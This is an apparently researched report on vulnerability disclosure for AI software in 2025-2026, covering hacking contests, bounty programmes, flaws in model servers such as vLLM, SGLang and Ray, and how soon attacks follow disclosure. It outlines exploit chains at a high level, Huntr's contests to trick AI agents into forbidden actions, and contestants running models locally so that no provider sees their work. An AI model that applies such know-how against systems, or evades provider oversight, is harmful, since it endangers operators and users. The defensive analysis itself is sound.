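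None of the teams Trend Micro asked had used Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, or belonged to an AI company's security programme. The results therefore reflect what skilled people could do with generally available tools in the spring of 2026. The Trend Micro researcher who tried such tools got close to working exploits before the agent flagged the conversation as a possible breach of its rules. He came to think the harness, the program that gives a model its tools and feeds it the results, may matter more than the model. He expects future contestants to build their own harnesses, perhaps with models run on their own machines so that nobody else sees what they find.

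ZDI used AI to sort the submissions it received and filter out poor ones. Childs said that an analyst now looks at "20 cases instead of 1,000". Security Point Break said that the 450% increase was not noise. If Childs's numbers are roughly representative, though, 98% of submissions never reach a person, so most must be worthless, duplicates or wrongly discarded.

Outsiders can't easily check whether the filter discards real flaws, and ZDI has published no error rate for it. If 1% of the 980 discarded cases were real flaws, ZDI would be missing about ten, half the number of cases its analyst sees. Researchers whose reports the filter rejects can still go to the vendor, but they may conclude that they were mistaken.

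### New rules and the results in Ireland

In July, ZDI changed the entry rules for its contest in Cork, citing the "overwhelming amount of registrations" and the late entries in Berlin. Contestants now needed to have earned at least $15,000 from ZDI over their lifetime, either at earlier contests or through its regular bounty programme. ZDI could also admit up to ten newcomers of its choice. It said it would close registration at 80 entries.

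The contest ran from 6 to 8 October and drew 29 teams, according to Antipov's *98 уязвимостей за три дня. Pwn2Own раздал участникам больше $1,26 млн* (2026). These are the wins over AI software that Muncaster reported for the first day and Pixel Magazine's *Galaxy S26 volta a cair no Pwn2Own com três novos ataques* (2026) reported for the second.

| Date | Team | Target | What the team used |
|---|---|---|---|
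| 6 October | Xint | LiteLLM | Poor checking of input, and code injection |
| 6 October | VinSOC | Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Five zero-days |
| 6 October | Ikotas Labs | Codex | One argument injection bug |
| 7 October | Out Of Bounds | Dynamo | No details; $40,000 prize |
| 7 October | Ikotas Labs | Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Seven zero-days |

LiteLLM and Codex had both been hacked in May, and contestants hacked them again with the latest updates installed. The one attempt on Oracle's database in May had failed, but two teams now hacked it on consecutive days. If none of their bugs overlapped, Oracle learned of twelve flaws. Both teams had to combine several bugs, so the database probably has more layers of defence than Codex, which was hacked with one bug.

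ZDI counted 98 zero-days in Ireland, up from 73 in 2025, and the prizes rose from $1,024,750 to $1,262,000. Muncaster put the first day's prizes at just over $368,000, but iGuRu.gr's *Pwn2Own 2026* (2026) gave $388,500, the figure that fits the final total.

Most of the prize money went to attacks on products other than AI. Teams earned $641,000 on the last day alone, largely for attacks on Google's Pixel 10 phone. Gibson reported that Ikotas Labs earned $300,000 for one of those attacks and became the first Japanese team to win Master of Pwn. It earned $61,000 for everything else, including attacks on Codex and Oracle. If the first team to break each of the four AI products in the table received the advertised $40,000, those wins earned $160,000, about 13% of the total. AI software had accounted for 38% of the prize money in Berlin.

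### Whom the entry rules exclude

ZDI had good reason to look at past earnings. A detailed white paper used to suggest that its author had spent weeks on the exploit, but a language model can now write a convincing one for an exploit that does not work. A record of $15,000 in bounties is much harder to fake because ZDI has already tested the work that earned them. The rule also discourages careless entries, since regular contestants want ZDI to accept them again.

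But a record with ZDI is only a rough measure of skill. Someone who has reported serious flaws directly to OpenAI or NVIDIA for years may have earned nothing from ZDI. AI software is also new, and the engineers who work with a gateway like LiteLLM every day may know it best without ever having entered a hacking contest. The rule favors established teams, which have good reason to concentrate on a phone that carries a $300,000 prize. It could therefore reduce attention to AI products, although the October results alone cannot show that it did.

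Researchers with modest earnings may be in the most awkward position, because bad luck in one draw could keep them out of the next contest. Yoseop Kim broke Megatron Bridge in Berlin with a new bug and received $10,000. Without other payments from ZDI, Kim would have fallen $5,000 short of the October requirement and might not have counted as a newcomer either. A contestant drawn first for the same target would have earned $20,000 and qualified.

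Excluded researchers can sell flaws to ZDI through its regular programme until they reach $15,000, which also benefits ZDI, or they can report to the vendor. A direct report may be better for users, as it was with Firefox. But the vendor receives a report that nobody has tested at the contest, among hundreds of others written with the help of AI tools, and may take longer to recognise a serious flaw.

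ZDI could probably have admitted more researchers without a track record in October. It counted "more than 60 entries" in its schedule, well below the limit of 80. Unless many teams dropped out before the draw, the earnings rule had cut the number of entries further than the schedule required.

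## Bounties, a rival contest and independent research

Researchers who could not get a place at Pwn2Own in 2026 could take flaws in AI software elsewhere. One alternative, Huntr, a bounty programme for open-source AI software, stopped accepting reports about code on 30 June, just before ZDI tightened its own entry rules. Wiz had held a rival contest, zeroday.cloud, in December 2025, and both attempts on AI software there failed. Security companies also publish their own research. In November 2025, for example, Oligo described six model servers that received data in the same dangerous way.

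| Route | What it looks for | Reward | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huntr, until June 2026 | A flaw in a listed open-source project, with a proof of concept | Up to $3,000 for the best-paid kind | The report, normally after 90 days |
| zeroday.cloud | A complete takeover, shown live | $10,000 to $300,000 | The product and the result, on the day |
| Oligo's research | Whatever its staff choose to study | None, but it advertises Oligo's security software | The cause, the affected projects and the state of each fix |

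### How Huntr worked and why it closed

Protect AI, a company that secures AI systems, bought Huntr in August 2023 and refocused it on AI and machine-learning projects. Palo Alto Networks, a much larger security company, acquired it in July 2025.

Huntr wrote its *Participation Guidelines* for projects run by one person or a few volunteers. A researcher submitted a private report with a proof of concept, and Huntr invited the maintainer to confirm or reject it. The researcher received a bounty if the maintainer confirmed the report. Whoever wrote the fix, usually the maintainer, also received a bounty, which gave volunteers an incentive that Pwn2Own lacks.

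If the maintainer did not answer, Huntr's staff decided within 45 days whether the flaw was real. Huntr then scheduled the report for publication 90 days after it arrived, unless the maintainer had asked for a reasonable extension. The researcher could still earn the bounty if the maintainer stayed silent, but the public might learn of a flaw that nobody had fixed. Huntr could also insist on a CVE against a maintainer's wishes if the flaw seriously endangered many users.

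Like ZDI, Huntr paid only for flaws in software that people can install, and excluded attacks on live websites. It usually rejected flaws that an attacker could not reach over a network. For example, a library that loaded pickle files did not qualify unless it also ran a server that let strangers upload them.

Malicious model files had their own bounty programme. A valid entry could run code when a program loaded the file or hide a backdoor in the model itself. Huntr's *New top bounty* offered up to $1,500 for pickle files and up to $3,000 for other formats. The lower price for pickle makes sense because its danger is well known. A flaw in a format that people choose for its safety is more valuable because they will open such files less carefully. Huntr credits one of its researchers, Mevlüt Akçam, with finding CVE-2025-1550, which allowed a malformed file to run code as soon as Keras, a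 library for building models, loaded it.

Huntr's *Pivoting Archive Slip Bugs into High-Value AI/ML Bounties* also ranked ways of getting a malicious file past the company's own scanners among the more valuable finds. Reports of these help both the company that sells the scanners and the people who rely on them. Everyone else may not hear about them, since Huntr promised neither a CVE nor a publication date for flaws in model files.

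The $3,000 bounty was the highest on the site, according to Huntr's *GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, but it was much smaller than the $40,000 first prize for Ollama or LiteLLM in Berlin. Researchers who found the best flaws had good reason to save them for a contest. Huntr's advantages were that it accepted reports all year and didn't require researchers to get a visa or make an attack work on stage.

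Huntr cited the burden on maintainers as a major reason for closing the programme for code. It froze the remaining reports on 31 July 2026 and said it would not process, pay for or publish any of them. A report that arrived on the last day, 30 June, had only 31 days in the queue, fewer than the 45 Huntr allowed itself for a decision, and the maintainer could make it lapse by not replying.

Huntr said that keeping these reports private would protect the projects, but it will do so only until someone else finds the same flaws. Researchers could export their reports and send them directly to the maintainers, and Huntr advised projects to switch to other services, such as GitHub's private reporting system. The programme for model files stayed open.

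Huntr has replaced its old bounties with competitions in which people try to trick AI agents into forbidden actions. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* gives a stock brokerage assistant and a medical triage bot as examples, each in a sandbox that Huntr controls. Software checks whether a prompt has worked, so no maintainer has to read anything. However, the targets are invented, and most of the attacks are of a kind that Pwn2Own's rules exclude. Palo Alto Networks may learn something about defending agents from a successful prompt, but the prompt will not lead to a fix for a flaw in a model server.

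### A contest in which no AI target fell

Wiz organised zeroday.cloud with Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, and held it in London on 10 and 11 December 2025. Wiz's *Introducing zeroday.cloud* advertised up to about $4.5 million for attacks on 21 open-source products that clouds depend on. The AI category covered Ollama, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit and vLLM, a widely used model server. For most products, contestants had to take control of the product over a network without any action by a user. For container software, they had to escape onto the host. The format resembled Pwn2Own's, and Trend Micro accused Wiz of copying parts of that contest's rules word for word, according to SecurityWeek's *$4.5 Million Offered in New Cloud Hacking Competition*.

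The table adds up the results in Wiz's *Zero‑Days in the Age of AI* (2025).

| Target | Attempts | Successes | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redis | 5 | 5 | $150,000 |
| PostgreSQL | 3 | 3 | $90,000 |
| MariaDB | 1 | 1 | $30,000 |
| Linux kernel | 1 | 1 | $40,000 |
| Grafana | 1 | 1 | $10,000 |
| vLLM | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Ollama | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| **Total** | **13** | **11** | **$320,000** |

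Wiz paid out about 7% of the advertised sum. Nobody attempted the web server nginx, which carried the largest prize, up to $300,000. SecurityWeek reported that the top database prize was $100,000, for an attack that needed no login. Each of the nine database attacks earned $30,000, so they probably needed a login.

How AI software fared at zeroday.cloud depends partly on how Redis is classified. ZDI had treated Redis as an AI target in Berlin that May, while Wiz listed it under databases. By ZDI's definition, zeroday.cloud had five successful attacks on AI software.

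As with Oracle's database in Berlin, the failed attempts on vLLM and Ollama are weak evidence that the products are secure, because each faced a single attempt that ran out of time. Wiz wrote that one of the two exploits would have given access to companies' private models, datasets and prompts, which suggests that the organisers took it seriously.

Less than eight weeks later, the developers of vLLM disclosed a way to take over a server remotely. As in Triton, an error message that revealed too much made the rest of the attack practical. Operating systems put a program's data at random addresses so that attackers cannot predict where it is. Debian's *CVE-2026-22778* explains that an invalid image made vLLM return an error message containing one of these addresses, which reduced the number of possible locations from four billion to about eight. A malicious video could then exploit a second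 flaw, in the video decoder, to run the attacker's commands.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that vLLM requires no login by default, though an attack worked only if the server was running a model that accepts video. The flaw affected every version from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, probably including the version used on stage in London. Bohdan Ivanenko, who made the attempt there, may have used a different flaw.

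Ollama has a similar history. Paul Gerste, one of the two people who attempted it in London, had tried before. His *Lethal Language Models* describes how he failed to exploit Ollama for Pwn2Own but later succeeded through a bug in how it reads GGUF, a common format for model files. In May 2026, Out Of Bounds took over Ollama in Berlin. The same month, The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) reported another flaw in its GGUF reader, which let strangers copy the program's memory and probably affected more than 300,000 servers. This flaw would not have won a prize in London, because it leaks data without giving the attacker control.

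An operator can learn more from this repeated trouble with model files, together with the bug that FuzzingLabs lost, than from the failed attempt. Nobody attempted the Container Toolkit in London, but two teams hacked it in Berlin five months later. Wiz does not appear to have announced a 2026 edition of zeroday.cloud.

### The same flaw in six model servers

A large model often runs as several processes, sometimes on several machines, which send each other work. Many model servers written in Python do this with a messaging library called ZeroMQ. The library's Python version has a convenient function that receives a message and turns it straight back into a Python object with pickle, which lets the sender run code on the receiving machine. This is tolerable if only the server's own processes can send messages.

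In *ShadowMQ*, Lumelsky (2025) reported that several model servers accepted such messages over a network without checking who sent them. Lumelsky, a researcher at Oligo, first noticed the problem in 2024 in Llama Stack, Meta's software for running its Llama models, and then looked for it elsewhere.

| Project | Fixed | What the developers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
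| vLLM | May 2025 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | May 2025 | Required proof that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular's Max Server | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, another data format |
| SGLang | Only partly by November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | Not by November 2025 | Nothing |

These fixes differ in strength. Meta and Modular removed the format that made the attack possible. NVIDIA kept unknown senders out, but an attacker who obtains the key may still be able to send harmful data. Anyone who stayed on vLLM's old engine probably still had the flaw. The flaw's severity was also in dispute, since The Hacker News (2025) lists scores of both 6.3 and 9.3 for the version in Llama Stack.

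Lumelsky blames copied code for the vulnerability's spread. The evidence is good for SGLang, where the vulnerable file begins "Adapted from vLLM", and Lumelsky says that Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence is weaker for Meta and NVIDIA, whose programmers could have made the same mistake independently by using the same convenient function. If developers copied the code, someone can trace the copies and warn their owners, but if they chose the function independently, the library needs a clearer warning or a safer default.

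Oligo also found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet. Only some clearly belonged to model servers, and ZeroMQ has many other uses, so not all of them were necessarily vulnerable. An attacker who reached a vulnerable machine could steal data or use its processors to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals had already done this through Ray, a computing tool whose maker disputed the reported flaw.

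As with llama.cpp and LM Studio, repairing one project can put the users of another at greater risk. When vLLM's flaw became public in May 2025, anyone could learn which function was dangerous and how vLLM had used it. An attacker could then search other projects for the same lines, and the comment in SGLang's file made that search easy. The method was public before SGLang had a full fix. SGLang's flaw also had no CVE at that point, so a scanner that compares installed software with a list of CVEs would not have warned SGLang's users.

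The safest course is to fix all the copies before anyone publishes the vulnerability, as Redis and Valkey did when they released their patches on the same day. Valkey openly began as a copy of Redis, but a model server may contain one borrowed file among hundreds. Open-source licences generally let people copy code without telling its author, so the developers who fix the original may not know whom to warn.

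### SGLang's further flaws

In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more flaws in which SGLang accepted pickle data from untrusted sources. SGLang's developers fixed both in version 0.5.10. Two groups had found one of the flaws independently. Antiproof, a security research team, reported it to the developers on 10 March, and the company Orca Security published its own account the next day.

Antiproof had found three other flaws at the same time, two of which allowed remote code execution. CERT/CC told the developers about them on 2 April and received no response. Forty-six days later, in line with its 45-day policy, it published them without a patch in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026).

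One of the three was again a ZeroMQ connection that accepted pickle data. CERT/CC described it as open to the network by default. According to Antiproof, the code's default allowed only local connections, but every example of running the server in SGLang's installation guide changed that setting. Many operators will have copied these examples, so the safer default probably protected few of them.

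On 30 July, CERT/CC published six more unpatched flaws. One let attackers bypass a filter that SGLang had added to block dangerous pickle contents. The filter blocked only items on a list, so attackers could get past it with any harmful item the list omitted. The developers had begun moving to msgpack, but SGLang still used pickle unless the operator changed a setting. CERT/CC advised operators to change the setting and to keep the server off untrusted networks.

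After Oligo named SGLang as incompletely fixed, other researchers had an obvious place to look, so these repeated findings do not prove that it is worse written than its rivals. The developers' silence is still a problem for operators, because nobody outside the project can tell when the next patch will come.

### More reports, and better ones

By 2026, AI tools had made it easy to produce a security report, and programmes that paid for reports were affected first. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, stopped accepting reports through Huntr. In *huntr.com discontinued*, Apache complained that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded". Most reports sent through Apache's own channel also involved AI by then, but Apache found Huntr's especially careless. Payment may explain part of the difference, since Huntr paid for reports and Apache did not. Huntr's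 users had also bypassed Apache's documented procedure.

The effect is easiest to follow at curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations. Curl is not AI software, but its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, regularly publishes figures on the reports it receives. The project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026 because false reports overwhelmed its small team, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

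Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, writes that the reports then improved, starting around March, and calls the result "high quality chaos". Willison (2026), in *26th May 2026*, quotes figures from Stenberg showing that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Nearly all of these reports showed signs of AI assistance, and about 15% to 16% described a real vulnerability, according to a summary in daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. At that rate, curl's volunteers could expect to confirm about one vulnerability a week.

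Many of the other reports described ordinary bugs with no security consequences. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg put their share of all reports at about 43% earlier in the year, so well over half of the reports pointed to something worth fixing. The AI scanner he was reviewing was better at finding bugs but worse at judging them. Of its 45 findings, 5 were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, 3 were not bugs, and 1 recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about.

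It is hard to know how much curl gained by ending its bounty payments. The reports improved within weeks, which fits the idea that bounties had attracted careless people, but AI models were also getting better. HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other organisations, received 46,947 submissions in March 2026, up 76% in a year, and judged about a quarter of them, or nearly 12,000, valid and exploitable, according to The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?*.

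Good reports can burden maintainers more than bad ones. A maintainer can reject an obviously made-up report in a few minutes, but a long and credible one takes hours to check, and if it is right, somebody has to write and test a patch. Stenberg was working longer hours than ever before as reports continued to arrive.

HackerOne cited this imbalance when it paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for open-source projects, on 27 March 2026. The fund had set aside 80% of its rewards for finding flaws and 20% for fixing them, and AI-assisted researchers were now finding flaws faster than projects could fix them. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that the fund had paid more than $1.5 million since 2012. The pause also ended payments at projects that had not asked for it, including Node.js, which lets developers run JavaScript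 outside a browser. Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains that the project had relied on the fund since 2016.

Other programmes stayed open but set stricter requirements for researchers. GitHub now tells newcomers to read its list of ineligible findings and build a working proof of concept before submitting a report. This should remove many false reports, but it does little about the shortage of people to repair real flaws. Huntr paid a bounty to whoever wrote the fix, and paying more for patches might help, but money cannot quickly increase the number of people who know a project's code well enough to change it safely.

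curl has kept up so far, with some strain. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced that the release of 14 October would fix 22 flaws at once. The project had brought the date forward by a few weeks because one of them was serious.

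## Ray, a flaw its maker did not accept

Coordinated disclosure works only if the vendor agrees that there is something to fix. In August 2023, the security company Bishop Fox told Anyscale, which develops the program Ray, that anyone who could reach a Ray system over a network could run commands on it without logging in. Anyscale held that Ray exists to run whatever code it receives, and that users should keep strangers off the network. The company added an optional built-in login only in November 2025. By then criminals had exploited the flaw, CVE-2023-48022, in two campaigns.

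### What the job interface does

Ray runs a Python program across a group of machines called a cluster. Companies use it to prepare data and to train and run models that are too large for one machine. It has been downloaded more than 237 million times, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*.

A user starts work on a cluster by sending its main machine a job, which includes a command. Ray runs the command, which starts a program that can hand out tasks to all the other machines. In 2023 the job interface required no password by default, so a stranger who could connect to it could send a job just as an employee could. Ray's *Security* warns that Ray does not distinguish a training experiment from software that hides an intruder.

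Bishop Fox (2023) showed that an attacker could take over every machine in a cluster this way. In a typical installation on Amazon's cloud, the attacker could also try to obtain Ray's credentials, which by default gave full control of the company's rented machines and stored files.

### Five reports and four fixes

Bishop Fox reported three flaws on 28 August 2023 and gave Anyscale 90 days. Protect AI, which then owned Huntr, had already received reports of two of them. The third flaw was the missing login. The researcher Bryce Bearchell submitted two reports of it to Huntr in the same period, but neither succeeded because Anyscale held that the behaviour was intended.

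Protect AI published its findings on 16 November, together with an attack module for Metasploit, a widely used security testing tool. The module worked by sending a job, but Protect AI did not list the missing login as a vulnerability. An exploit was therefore public before anyone had publicly named the flaw. Bishop Fox named it on 27 November, 91 days after its report.

Anyscale replied three days later in its *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It had fixed four of the five flaws that researchers had reported, and it released version 2.8.1 with the latest fixes on 1 December. It did not consider the fifth a vulnerability, "or even a bug". Ray was designed to let anyone inside the cluster's network run code, so Anyscale thought the boundary to defend was the edge of that network. It had considered adding a login but feared that users would trust it too much and neglect to isolate their clusters.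 It conceded that reasonable people could disagree, and promised a login in a future release.

### The first campaign

In March 2024, Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described attacks on companies in education, cryptocurrency, biopharma and other fields. Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters, most of which contained cryptocurrency miners or programs that gave the intruders a way back in.

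Oligo saw evidence that the attackers had copied password hashes, which are scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to recover. The machines also held database passwords, private keys to other machines, and access tokens for OpenAI, Slack and the payment company Stripe. The attackers could have used all of these, but Oligo does not show that they did.

Oligo estimated that the machines were worth almost a billion dollars. It cited an annual rental price of up to $858,480 for one machine, so renting about 1,165 of the most expensive kind for a year would cost that much. The estimate does not measure what the attackers earned. One of them ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a mining pool, a group of miners who share their proceeds, which does not suggest earnings near a billion dollars.

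The campaign's starting date is also uncertain. MITRE's *ShadowRay* follows Oligo in dating it from September 2023, before the flaw was public, because a server used in the attacks had been accepting connections since 5 September. But the server's owner may have been using it for something else at the time. The safer starting date is 21 February 2024, the date of the first miner that Oligo noticed. That was 97 days after Protect AI released the Metasploit module.

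Anyscale again declined to treat the flaw as a bug. Its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* called the affected clusters misconfigured and offered a script that checks whether outsiders can reach Ray's ports. Anyscale acknowledged that the script could miss an open port on some networks. A larger problem was that operators were unlikely to run it unless they already suspected trouble.

### The second campaign

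Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, reported that different attackers were exploiting the same flaw, possibly since September 2024. The attackers sent a test job to many addresses and noted which machines ran it. They used Ray's own scheduling functions to start a miner on every machine in a cluster, and used captured clusters to look for more victims. Comments in the attack code suggest that a language model wrote some of it.

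To avoid detection, the attackers limited their miners to about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid their GPU use from Ray's dashboard. They also shut down miners that rival criminals had installed. Besides mining, they stole database credentials and used some machines to flood other websites with traffic. One captured cluster had more than a thousand machines and would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. On another victim's server, they could reach 240 GB of compressed source code, models and data.

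Removing the attackers' accounts achieved little. They stored their programs on GitLab, which took down their account on 5 November 2025. By 10 November they had moved to GitHub. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, and they had a new account within two hours.

### How many servers were exposed

In 2024, Oligo reported "thousands" of compromised servers, based on the clusters its staff had found and examined. In November 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz gave two figures for servers exposed to the internet, over 200,000 and more than 230,000. Both came from Shodan, a search engine that scans the internet and records which services respond.

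The later figures count Ray dashboards that answered a scan, and according to the report, only a portion were confirmed as vulnerable or already compromised. Some were honeypots, which probably became more common after Oligo drew attention to Ray. A caption in the same report describes a tenfold increase, which would mean at least 20,000 dashboards in 2024, although according to the text there had been only a few thousand. Exposure clearly grew a great deal, but nobody can work out the number of victims from these counts.

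### The case for and against Anyscale

Anyscale never hid how Ray worked, and operators could protect themselves without a patch by blocking outside connections. The company's worry about false confidence was also reasonable. Ray now has a login that uses a shared secret called a token, but anyone who can read the traffic on an unencrypted connection can steal the token. The developers still tell users to isolate their clusters.

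But many users never read the security documentation, and some who understood the danger could not follow the advice. In *Security best practice for ray tune with on-premise cluster*, a forum post, a user of Ray 2.6 worried that any computer could run code on the cluster. A firewall would have helped, but the user lacked the administrator rights to set one up. Oligo also found that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a system for managing containers, encouraged people to expose the dashboard, so Anyscale could hardly expect them to follow its warning elsewhere in the documentation.

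A later flaw showed the weakness of relying on a trusted network. Many developers run Ray on their own laptops, out of reach of strangers on the internet. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could still send commands to Ray through a developer's Firefox or Safari browser. The attacker did not need to get past the firewall because the browser was already behind it. Anyscale accepted that this was a flaw and fixed it in November 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) attributes this flaw to the "longstanding decision" to leave important functions without a login. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27482* (2026) describes a similar flaw that let a web page delete jobs.

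The critics have the better argument. A login would have stopped the automated attacks in both campaigns, even on clusters whose owners had misconfigured the network. Anyscale could change the default once, whereas hundreds of thousands of operators each had to notice and correct the problem. The CVE Program's rules also support the critics, because they treat a missing login as a vulnerability when it is the default.

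Other companies have supplied some of the missing protection. Red Hat, for example, now isolates Ray clusters by default, but only for people who run Ray on its OpenShift AI platform.

### What the "disputed" label does

MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 but also carries the tag "disputed". The tag means someone contests the entry, and the CVE Program does not rule on who is right. According to Oligo, many scanners ignore disputed entries. Oligo sells a product that detects attacks on running software, so it benefits from pointing out what scanners miss, but the public databases support its complaint.

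Google's OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, did not contain the flaw when Oligo checked in early 2024. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023), a copy of GitHub's advisory, shows that GitHub did not review the entry until 30 September 2025, 22 months after publication. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-48022 ray* (2025) dates the company's tracking entry to August 2025. Security teams that relied on these sources could easily have been unaware of the flaw during the first campaign.

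The entries also omit affected versions, which matters because scanners usually compare a program's version number with a list of affected versions. The official record lists only 2.6.3 and 2.8.0, the versions that Bishop Fox tested. GitHub's range ends at 2.49.2, although the next versions had no login either. VulnCheck published a second CVE for leaving the login off by default, and GitHub's *Ray's New Token Authentication is Disabled By Default* (2025) ends the range for that CVE at 2.52.0. A cluster running version 2.56.1, released in July 2026, would match none of these three lists, but it would still start without a login unless its operator had turned one on.

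Some records list the wrong type of flaw. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023) classes it as server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on their behalf. This error probably remains from a mix-up by Bishop Fox, which accidentally swapped the identifiers of two flaws and corrected the mistake within a week.

In practice, CISA has treated the two Ray flaws differently. It added the browser flaw to its KEV list on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to act. The official record of the disputed flaw shows no KEV listing, despite two documented campaigns. The record still carries CISA's assessment from 29 March 2024, in which the agency recognised only a proof of concept. CISA requires a clear remedy before it lists a flaw, so the lack of a patch may have kept this one out.

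### Why the deadline had no force

Two of CERT/CC's six events were missing throughout the first campaign and for most of the second.

| Event | CVE-2023-48022 |
|---|---|
| V, vendor aware | By 28 August 2023, though the open interface was a design choice from the start |
| X, exploit public | 16 November 2023 |
| P, public aware | 16 November 2023 through the exploit; Bishop Fox named the flaw on 27 November |
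| A, attacks observed | 21 February 2024 at the latest |
| F, fix ready | No patch; an optional login from 26 November 2025 |
| D, fix deployed | Only on clusters whose operators turned on the login |

If the missing steps, F and D, count as coming last, the order V-X-P-A satisfies five of the twelve preferences. Researchers could have satisfied at most six, because the other six require F or D to come first. The model has no event for an operator blocking outside connections, which was the only real protection available for two years.

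Bishop Fox set the same deadline for all three flaws. Anyscale fixed two of them by 1 December, four days after publication, so the deadline may have sped up those fixes. It could not speed up a patch for the missing login because Anyscale was not working on one. It also put little pressure on Anyscale to write one, because the company blamed any losses on users who had set up their networks badly.

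When a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, waiting for the disclosure deadline usually helps nobody. Secrecy gave Ray's users very little protection because the attack used a documented function. An early warning would have let owners close the port the same day. It would also have alerted criminals, and some owners would have missed it, but a longer wait would not have made those owners any safer. A researcher in this position should probably publish soon after the refusal and include instructions for protecting the system.

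### How the default changed

Anyscale added the promised login in version 2.52.0, almost two years after its first reply. Saglam (2025) announced it in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, three days after the report on the second campaign. The work covered every part of Ray, so it must have begun before that report rather than in response to it.

Operators still had to turn the login on themselves in August 2026. Ray's documentation from November 2026 describes a change in two stages. Version 2.59 turns the login on by default for clusters on a single machine, but one common command for starting a cluster still leaves it off, with a warning, if no token exists. Version 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. According to Ray's instructions for that version, the same command will then fail without a token unless the operator has deliberately disabled the login.

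The change was slow because every machine in a cluster and every program that connects to it needs the same token, so a sudden switch would have broken many working systems. If Anyscale had required a login when Ray was new, far fewer people would have had to change anything. The new default does not protect clusters that stay on an older version, and an owner who doesn't know that a dashboard is public has no particular reason to upgrade.

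## How long attacks take to follow a public exploit

The first known cryptocurrency miner on a Ray cluster appeared 97 days after an exploit became public. For Redis, a tracking service recorded an attack eight days after an exploit became public. Recent figures from larger studies vary even more, from an average of minus seven days (Google's incident response company Mandiant) to a median of 298 days (Luxembourg's Computer Incident Response Center). They differ mainly because they measure from different events and count different flaws. Attackers often strike before any exploit is public, and nobody has seen attacks on the great majority of published flaws. Data up to mid-2026 do not show that AI has shortened the time to attack, but such a change would be slow to appear in them.

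### Four intervals

"Time to exploit" is the interval from a stated starting event to the first observed attack. Many reports leave out the starting event, and some end the interval at something other than an attack. Four versions are common:

- **Exploit to attack** starts when anyone can find a working exploit.
- **Publication to attack** starts when the flaw becomes public, usually on the date of its CVE record.
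- **Patch to attack** starts when the vendor releases a fix.
- **Publication to listing** ends when a KEV list adds the flaw, which may be long after the first attack.

An operator deciding how long an update can wait needs to know how soon attacks follow a patch. The time from publication to listing is less useful because it depends on how quickly the list's maintainers hear of attacks and act on them.

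Ten hypothetical flaws show how far the four can differ. The numbers are days from publication, with negative numbers for events before it.

| Flaw | Patch | Public exploit | First attack | KEV listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | −90 | 3 |
| B | 30 | 2 | −30 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 0 | −5 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| F | 0 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| G | 0 | 10 | 13 | 39 |
| H | 0 | 12 | 20 | 70 |
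| I | 0 | 0 | 40 | 150 |
| J | 0 | 40 | 100 | 300 |

| Interval | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit to attack | −2 days | 2 days |
| Publication to attack | 6 days | 5 days |
| Patch to attack | −4 days | 5 days |
| Publication to listing | 60 days | 15 days |

The mean time from patch to attack is negative, even though seven of the ten patches came before the first attack, because attackers used flaw A 150 days before its patch. Without flaw A, the mean would be 12 days. Such extreme values barely affect the median. An analyst who counted only attacks that followed a patch would drop A, B and C and report a mean of 26 days.

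In real data, the delay can also be positive or negative depending on the event it is measured from. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, found that the exploits it studied appeared on average 37 days after the patch but 23 days before the CVE record. Vendors had often released a patch well before the CVE record was published.

Attack statistics define "zero-day" differently. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) counts a vulnerability as a zero-day if the first attack came on or before the day its CVE was published, while Mandiant counts it as one if the first attack came before a patch. The Chroma flaw of May 2026 became public with no patch available, so a first attack a week later would have made it a zero-day by Mandiant's definition and an n-day by the paper's.

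### Attacks that begin before disclosure

Some attackers exploit a flaw for months before it is made public. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, looked for such cases in records from 11 million computers running Symantec's antivirus software. The software had logged the programs that users downloaded, including malicious ones that nobody yet recognised. Once Symantec had identified the malware that exploited a newly published flaw, the researchers could search the old logs for the same files.

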